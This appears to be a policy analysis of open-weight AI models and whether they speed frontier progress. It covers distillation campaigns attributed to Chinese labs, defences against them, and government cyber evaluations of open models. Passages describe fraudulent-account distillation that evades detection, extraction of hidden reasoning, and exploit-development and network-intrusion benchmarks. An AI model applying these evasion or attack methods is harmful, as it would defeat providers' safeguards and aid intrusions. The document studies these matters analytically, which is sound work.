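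Competition can also lead companies to publish more weights. The computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that he expected Chinese developers and smaller American labs to put more pressure on the leading companies to release capable open models. In October 2026 Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and expects the open one to be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the closed one.

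### Followers and the frontier

An open release that helps a developer reach GPT-5's level sooner speeds up a follower. It speeds up the frontier only if it helps someone build a model better than any that exists earlier than they would have otherwise. Faster followers shorten the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread, while a faster frontier makes the ability appear sooner.

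Open releases may mainly help followers, because the leading closed labs can afford far larger training runs than most open developers and keep many of their best ideas secret. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will stay important. Past advances also fit this view. In each of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues identify, a closed lab made the first advance and others reproduced it. Reasoning models followed the same pattern, with o1 coming before R1.

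The main reply is that closed labs also use open research. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, but they do not say how many or how much these contributed. The 2026 report adds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, everything done to a model after pretraining. Open developers have published many post-training methods, including GRPO, so they are contributing to an increasingly important part of the process.

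A more efficient method can help a rich lab as much as a poor one. Suppose a closed lab has 100 units of computing power and an open developer has 20, and someone publishes a method that gets the same results with half the computing. If both adopt it, they can do what previously took 200 and 40 units. The open developer still has a fifth of the closed lab's effective computing power, but the frontier has moved forward. If the closed lab had already found an equivalent method privately, only the open developer gains.

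The lag between open and closed models cannot settle whether open releases speed up capability research. A stable lag could mean that open research has little effect, or that it speeds up open and closed development equally. A shrinking lag could mean that open developers are catching up without changing the pace of the frontier. The main disagreement is about how often open researchers discover something that the closed labs do not already know. The closed labs could answer this from their own records but have little reason to publish the answer.

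GRPO may have done little for the leading lab. OpenAI had trained o1 before R1 appeared, so it already had a method that worked, though DeepSeek's might still have been simpler or cheaper in some respects. Closed labs that had not yet trained a good reasoning model had more to learn from R1, and it may have helped them compete with OpenAI sooner. This could indirectly push the frontier forward if OpenAI worked faster to stay ahead.

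### Cheaper models and research budgets

Lower prices could slow the closed labs or speed them up. Ball's argument that open weights are decelerationist depends on lower profits leaving the labs with less to spend on the next model. But a lab can also respond to a shrinking advantage by replacing its model sooner.

A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a closed lab earns an extra $1 billion a month only while its model is better than any open one. Each new model costs the lab $2 billion, and open developers at first take eight months to catch up. Over those eight months, the lab nets $6 billion if it releases one model and $4 billion if it releases two, so it prefers the slower schedule.

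If open developers instead catch up in four months, a lab that releases once in eight months earns the extra income for only four months, which leaves $2 billion after costs. Releasing twice keeps it ahead for all eight months and leaves $4 billion. Stronger open competition therefore leads the lab to release more often.

If each new model costs $5 billion instead, the result is the opposite. With an eight-month lead, one release makes $3 billion in profit. With a four-month lead, one release loses $1 billion and two lose $2 billion. The lab would do better to invest less, and investors would be wise to stop funding the lab. So the effect of price pressure depends on how much a new model costs compared with the extra income it brings while ahead.

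The leading labs' finances in 2026 suggest that they can still afford to continue their research. According to Patience, Anthropic told investors that its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 147 percent to 45 percent. Open competition may have contributed, although few companies of that size could have sustained the earlier rate. These figures do not suggest that open models had already cut the leading labs' research budgets, but they also do not show how much more the labs would have earned without open competition.

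### Two models of the race

Theorists have tried to work out when companies would choose openness and what it would do to the pace of research. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, focus on the choice. In their model, several developers compete, and each cares about its position relative to its best competitor. A developer that opens its model gains something itself, because outsiders improve the model and good researchers want to join the company. Its competitors also gain, because they can study and use what it has published. If we write *dᵢ* for developer *i*'s position without any openness, *δᵢ* for what it gains by opening its own model, and Δ*ⱼᵢ* for what it gains when developer *j* opens, its position is

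*μᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *δᵢaᵢ* + Σ Δ*ⱼᵢaⱼ*,

where the sum covers all the other developers and each *a* is 1 for an open model and 0 for a closed one. A second version of the model allows values in between, to represent partial openness such as the release of weights without training data. The developer tries to maximise *μᵢ* minus the position of its best competitor.

In a hypothetical example, the leader has a capability score of 100, a second developer has 80 and a third has 70. If the second developer opens its model, it gains 5, the leader gains 2 because it has little to learn, and the third gains 10. The second developer's gap to the leader shrinks from 20 to 17, so opening is worthwhile. If the leader opens its model instead, it also gains 5, but the second developer gains 12. The leader's advantage falls from 20 to 13, so it keeps its model closed.

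The paper's most relevant result is that developers who are far enough behind have a reason to open their models, because doing so helps the leader little. This fits the behaviour of the main companies. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, Chinese companies that trail them publish theirs, and Meta kept Muse Wonder closed when it reached the frontier. Data on earlier releases are also consistent with the result. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

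The result also implies that a restriction on the leading labs could eventually reduce openness. If the restriction held those labs back long enough for a Chinese open developer to take the lead, that developer would then have the same reasons as any leader to keep its models closed.

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that openness speeds up research, so their model can't show whether it does. Each time a developer opens its model, total progress rises by the gains that the formula assigns to everyone. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the second developer's release adds 17 points in total but moves the frontier forward by only 2. The researchers also assume that the gains from different releases are independent, that companies know the size of those gains, and that companies care only about scientific progress relative to their best rival. The model leaves out prices, profits and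 safety.

In a different model, complete openness slows research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs, but each lab considers only its own share of the damage. In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months. They would take 69 months under a rule that set one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

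If every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead by working harder, so the prize would no longer reward speed. All the labs would also share a single frontier, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. They would then slow to the pace the common rule would set, even if no one imposed it. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the prediction about openness assumes that labs publish everything immediately.

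Today's open releases remove little of the incentive to race. Gan notes that a delayed release gives the publishing lab a head start, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what labs publish. Most open-weight developers also withhold their data and training code, and the leading closed labs publish far less.

In Gan's model, open models can slow the frontier without cutting anyone's budget. If customers can get a similar model cheaply a few months later, the winner's prize is smaller. When Gan makes the outcome of the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, the racing labs take 29 months instead of 18. Halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain would have the same effect, because Gan multiplies these two quantities. This supports Ball's conclusion through a different argument, in which the labs could still afford to race but would have less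 reason to.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) shows that sharing partial results in academic science can delay the solution of a problem if it discourages important researchers from working on it. An AI company that expects others to copy its advance quickly might likewise decide that the research is not worth paying for. Whether this happens often enough to outweigh the benefits of sharing is an empirical question.

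### Evidence of cause and effect

The closest thing to a causal study of weight releases combines publication records with GitHub activity and finds a significant increase in research-related activity among language-model researchers after Meta released LLaMA. This suggests that open weights stimulate research, but ChatGPT had come out three months before LLaMA and GPT-4 followed within weeks, so any estimate has to separate LLaMA's effect from a general rush into the field. The study also measures how much researchers did, which may have little connection with how fast the best models improved. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a weight release on the pace of frontier progress.

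The backfire argument depends only on the additional releases that a restriction causes. Meta released LLaMA before Italy blocked ChatGPT, and DeepSeek published GRPO five months before OpenAI blocked traffic from China. Neither is evidence that those restrictions backfired, however much it sped up research.

Biology provides better causal evidence because economists could compare similar research materials with different access rules. Celera, a company racing to sequence the human genome, restricted the use of its gene data until a public project had sequenced the same genes, at most about two years later. The economist Heidi Williams found that these temporary restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20 to 30 percent. Another study examined agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in the late 1990s that loosened intellectual-property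 restrictions on academics' use of certain genetically engineered mice but not others. Follow-on research on the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of new directions.

These findings make it likely that open weights lead to more, and more varied, research by people outside the company that trained the model. They also suggest that even a temporary restriction can have lasting effects. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI. Many ordinary laboratories could do important work on a gene or a mouse once they had access, whereas a group that downloads Kimi K3 still lacks the computing power to train its successor. Celera's restrictions also affected the research material itself, while scientists who use a closed AI model can still run many experiments through the developer's service.

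## How much open models learn from closed ones

Open developers can learn from a closed model without seeing its weights by sending it questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and US companies and officials say Chinese developers relied on it heavily in 2026. If so, withholding a closed model could also slow open models down, because their developers would lose answers they would have used to catch up.

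### Training on another model's answers

Distillation involves a stronger model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. The distiller writes or collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves its answers. The distiller may then throw out bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

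loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a 20 percent chance adds 1.61 to the loss, and one to which it gives 80 percent adds only 0.22. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In the original method of distillation, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the student often learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, not just from the output the teacher chose. Outsiders who distil a closed model usually get only its text. The term "distillation" now also covers training on reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) and using a strong model to grade a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

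Distillation works well for skills that are visible in the text, such as breaking a problem into steps, using tools and writing code. Reasoning traces are especially useful. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

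Some things transfer poorly or not at all when an open model is trained on a closed model's answers. The answers don't show how the developer designed and trained the closed model, and they contain nothing on subjects that its filters block. They also contain too little text to teach the open model the general knowledge that a model gains in pretraining. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models trained on its answers either.

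### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, Anthropic (2026) described further campaigns and raised its count of the Chinese labs involved to seven. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts.

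| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
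| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. Some exchanges also produced no new answers to copy. Zhipu, for example, used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had recorded their customers' conversations with Claude.

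On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build the model. According to Quartz (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

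In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge, stating in a joint advisory that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They also called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic's evidence for the campaigns is fairly detailed. The company linked accounts to labs through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these attributions without Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the companies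 it accuses. It also favours limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them.

The claim that K3 learned from Fable has less public support. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. The agencies' advisory also has problems. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but they came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download.

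In Anthropic's own account, the main target of distillation appears to be Opus rather than Fable. Anthropic found that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and the vast majority went to Opus. Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable is the only one Anthropic describes in detail. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of Anthropic's September report, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model.

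Moonshot also had less than three weeks to use Fable before the K3 announcement, because the June order had switched the model off for 18 of the 37 days since its launch. Pretraining a model as large as K3 takes months, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stages of training. If Kratsios is right about Fable, the June order roughly halved the time Moonshot had to copy it.

China's Ministry of Commerce denied the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, saying that the US had no actual evidence and had ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. A short interval does make it unlikely that a developer built a whole model from a newly released rival model's answers. But it leaves time for fine-tuning, and Moonshot could have been learning from older Claude models for months.

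The ministry also accused the US of a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. Elon Musk made a similar point when he testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The claim that distillation is common responds to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't help establish how much K3 learned from Claude.

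Nobody outside the labs knows how much these campaigns contributed. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central, but these are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it helped. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 115 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 12 trillion on which LLM360 pretrained its much smaller K2-V2. A small amount of good data can still matter a lot in post-training, and Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these labs collected could improve a model significantly.

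Sokhansanj points to DeepSeek, which had some of China's strongest models even though Anthropic's February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July weaken this argument, but they came too late to explain DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was already out in April. DeepSeek may also have learned from other models, or used accounts that Anthropic missed.

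### Countermeasures

Anthropic first used classifiers to detect patterns typical of mass distillation, tightened checks on new accounts, and shared information with other labs. It later had Claude summarise its reasoning to make stolen transcripts less useful for training. On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that newer methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, the company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.

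Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same reduction as applying to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be able to collect large numbers of ordinary answers. Anthropic called its evidence early, and it cannot count attacks it does not detect.

OpenAI took similar steps after finding a campaign that began in the first week of July, as it describes in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, who reports these figures, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

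Hiding reasoning may also help less than it first appears to. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the distiller trains the student further.

### Kimi K3's uneven results

Some commentators see a sign of distillation in K3's test results. K3 came close to Fable 5 on long programming tasks, but government testers in the UK and US found that it scored less than half as high as the leading US models at developing software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of exploit development. The testers switched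 off the US models' outer safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly reach through the public service.

Filters can affect what a distiller gets. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

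K3's weakness at hacking is evidence of distillation only if the weakness would be less likely without distillation. Suppose someone initially gives even odds that K3 learned largely from filtered answers. If learning that way would produce the weakness 80 percent of the time, and other causes would produce it 50 percent of the time, the test results raise the probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. The increase would be smaller if other causes were more likely to produce the weakness.

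Moonshot may have concentrated on coding and agent work because customers pay for it and popular benchmarks measure it. K3 was also more than seven months behind on the hardest level of FrontierMath, although filters against hacking do not block mathematics. The model may do worse on the hardest problems in many fields, perhaps because Moonshot had less computing power for reinforcement learning than the leading US labs.

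K3's weakness at hacking may not be unusual for an open model. Before K3, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, and The Decoder reports that K3 fits that pattern. By some estimates, K3's general lag is about as long.

Anthropic's own research also makes the filter explanation less convincing. The company found that distilling a model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous hacking and biology abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A distilled K3 should therefore have gained some hacking skill despite the filters.

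K3's strengths may also have more than one explanation. Coutures, Drew and Holmes report in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that K3 beat Fable 5 on a leading coding leaderboard. A model trained only to imitate another would not normally surpass it, so Moonshot must have added something, such as its own reinforcement learning. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If so, extra computing power could explain some of the performance that others credit to distillation.

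### What happens when a lab withholds a model

Suppose open developers normally match a closed model four months after its release, and a closed lab withholds a finished model for six months. If open developers depend entirely on public access to closed models, they cannot start catching up until the release, so they match the model ten months after the lab finished it. If they advance independently, they match it four months after the lab finished it, while it is still unavailable.

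For cases in between, let *L* be the usual lag, *W* the time for which the lab withholds the model, and *d* the share of that time by which the open match slips. Then

time to an open match = *L* + *dW*.

With *d* = 0.5, the open match takes 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 months.

Withholding the closed model is most likely to backfire if open models develop independently of closed ones. In that case, the open model is the only one with its level of ability available to the public from the fourth month to the sixth, so anyone who needs that ability has a strong reason to adopt it. If open models depend fully on closed ones, society has ten months to prepare instead of four, and the closed model reaches the public well before the open one.

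Even if open developers depend entirely on closed models, competition between closed labs can shorten the delay. If a rival lab releases an equally good closed model after two months, open developers can learn from that model and catch up after six months instead of ten. Zhipu's switch from distilling Fable to distilling another company's model shows how readily a developer can change sources.

How much a restriction limits what open developers learn from closed models also depends on the kind of restriction. A lab that withdraws a model after months on sale cannot recover the answers that distillers have already saved. A ban on customers in one country may also do little, since Anthropic says distillers buy access through the same kind of resellers as ordinary Chinese customers. If Anthropic shuts those resellers down, it pushes more of those customers towards open models but also deprives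 open developers of training data. Whether open developers gain on balance depends on whether they need the customers or the data more.

### Evidence for dependence and independence

Mythos Preview provides a rough test of how much open models depend on closed ones. Anthropic's staff first used it three and a half months before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Open models usually lag closed ones by four months. If open developers depended fully on learning from closed models, they would have had to wait for Fable 5, and an open match would be expected about 7.5 months after the staff's first use. If they worked independently, it would be expected after four months. The actual match, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took a little over eight months.

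This fits dependence better than independence, but not by enough to settle the question. Estimates of the usual lag range from two to eight months, and if it is eight, independence would fit just as well. Labs also test most models for a while before releasing them, so even an independent developer would normally need more than four months after a closed model was finished to match it. Mythos may also have been a larger advance than most, and so harder to match by any method.

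The October countermeasures could provide a better test. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, and the measures work as well as Anthropic reports, Chinese open models should fall further behind in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, a shorter lag than K3's, but Moonshot could have collected much of its training data before the new defences took effect. A shortage of chips or faster progress in closed models could also lengthen the lag.

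Comparing different skills would also help show whether open models depend on closed ones. If they do, they should be weak wherever closed services filter their answers and should improve when a lab relaxes a filter. If they are equally weak at unfiltered tasks of similar difficulty, filters are probably not the reason. The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with distilled data and one without. Chinese labs could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study how much distillation improves dangerous abilities.

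Chinese labs have published much research that they could not have copied from a closed model's answers, because those answers do not reveal how the developer designed or trained the model. DeepSeek's GRPO is the best-known example. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model describes a way to reduce the memory a model needs during a long conversation, and Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a training algorithm that kept a pretraining run of 15.5 trillion tokens stable.

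This research makes full dependence on closed models unlikely, since a company without such skills could not train a model like K3 however many of Claude's answers it had. But a company can invent a better pretraining method and still rely on Claude for post-training examples. Some labs also depend on closed models for help with research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and work on model design, so losing access to a strong closed model could slow Alibaba's research even if it stopped distilling.

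Open developers may come to rely less on closed models as teachers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. LLM360 has already used gpt-oss-120b as a teacher. Smaller open developers can also learn from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model. But a teacher can pass on only the abilities it already has, so Moonshot, which developed K3.1 Pro, needs closed models or its own research to improve on it.

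## The spread of cyber and biological capabilities

The last claim of the backfire argument is that stronger open releases spread dangerous abilities. Government testers have measured the hacking skills of open models closely, and those skills rose fast in 2026. There is less evidence on biology, and it covers what models will answer more than what anyone could do with the answers. Researchers know least about how much harm people have done with open models.

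### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and closed models have consistently done best. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models released some months earlier.

Part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did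 about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. Its main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5.

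| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed equal on short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closed equal on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | None; below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full run on a range | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

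AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 figure comes from the short tasks, which AISI trusts more because it has many of them and only a few ranges. A model that stalls halfway through a range may lack hacking skill or may be unable to sustain a long plan, and the result does not show which. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also placed the model level with Opus 4.6.

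The costs are based on developers' advertised prices, so an attacker using other hardware would pay a different amount. An attacker who pays less can try more often, and one Opus run on the range costs as much as 71 runs of V4 Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

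### Kimi K3 and exploit development

Kimi K3 was the next open model AISI tested, this time with its American counterpart. CAISI (2026) published the joint evaluation on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The evaluation used The Last Ones again and added ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of whether a model can write exploits. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its developers did not intend.

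ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of possible milestones it reaches. The 16 kinds of milestone range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

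| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder. The scores make K3 look closer to the leaders than it was, because K3 reached many early milestones but never the one that gives an attacker control.

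K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. If K3's true success rate is 10 percent, an attacker who runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also includes a deliberate path for the attacker, and the model starts with access to the network. CAISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

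Attackers may get less help from the leading US models than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on those models, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards blocked nothing in the tests, so anyone who downloaded it could use the full ability the testers measured. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

Open models were already closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of a long attack through repeated setbacks, whereas GLM-5.2 usually got no further than reconnaissance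 or an early stage. But on Irregular's hardest set of tasks, K3 did useful research on vulnerabilities without turning it into any verified attack. The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters for the balance between attackers and defenders, because defenders can fix a flaw once they find it, while most attackers need a working exploit.

### The time taken to match Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. AISI had found that it was the first model that could complete The Last Ones. In its July study, AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Two open models have since come close enough to suggest that open models have made a similar jump.

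Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company withheld the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model, because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai built the model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of simulated environments, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, although Z.ai had aimed to improve the discovery of flaws rather than their exploitation. Some of this gain may have come from distillation, but a developer that loses access to closed models can still train its own models in simulated environments.

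CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, 2.8 points above GLM-5.3. That difference is too small to rank the two models, because Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, three points below its score in the joint evaluation.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result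 Irregular had seen from an open model.

The strongest evidence came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 is newer and more capable than Mythos Preview. It scores 78.0 percent on ExploitBench, for instance. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

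- On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but never finished.
- On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, neither model succeeded.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and two in ten with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent. The results support AISI's claim that the two are comparable, but not a claim that Kimi is better.

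No published test directly compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview. But a model that matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks is very probably at least as good at it as Mythos Preview, Mythos 5's weaker predecessor. The table counts from 7 April, when Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected partners.

| Evidence of a match | Open model | Weights published | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
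| One complete attack on The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 27 July | 3.6 |
| A similar score on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August | 4.7 |
| Level with Mythos 5 on three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 6.9 |

A single success by K3 is a low standard for equivalence, so five to seven months is the most reasonable estimate. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model, adds about six weeks. Either way, Anthropic's restriction gave its partners several months with the model before anyone could download an equivalent.

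Closed models have since improved. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planned route in, so the models had to find weaknesses that AISI had not planted. AISI thinks the lag between open and closed models has stayed about the same while both have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin cites, expects open models to reach the level of today's closed frontier in 2027. A lag of four to seven months from December would put that between April and July.

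### Tests of biological knowledge

In biology, no one has published a measure of the lag as detailed as AISI's for hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

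Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with the model after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results. One test covered troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory rather than from a book. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

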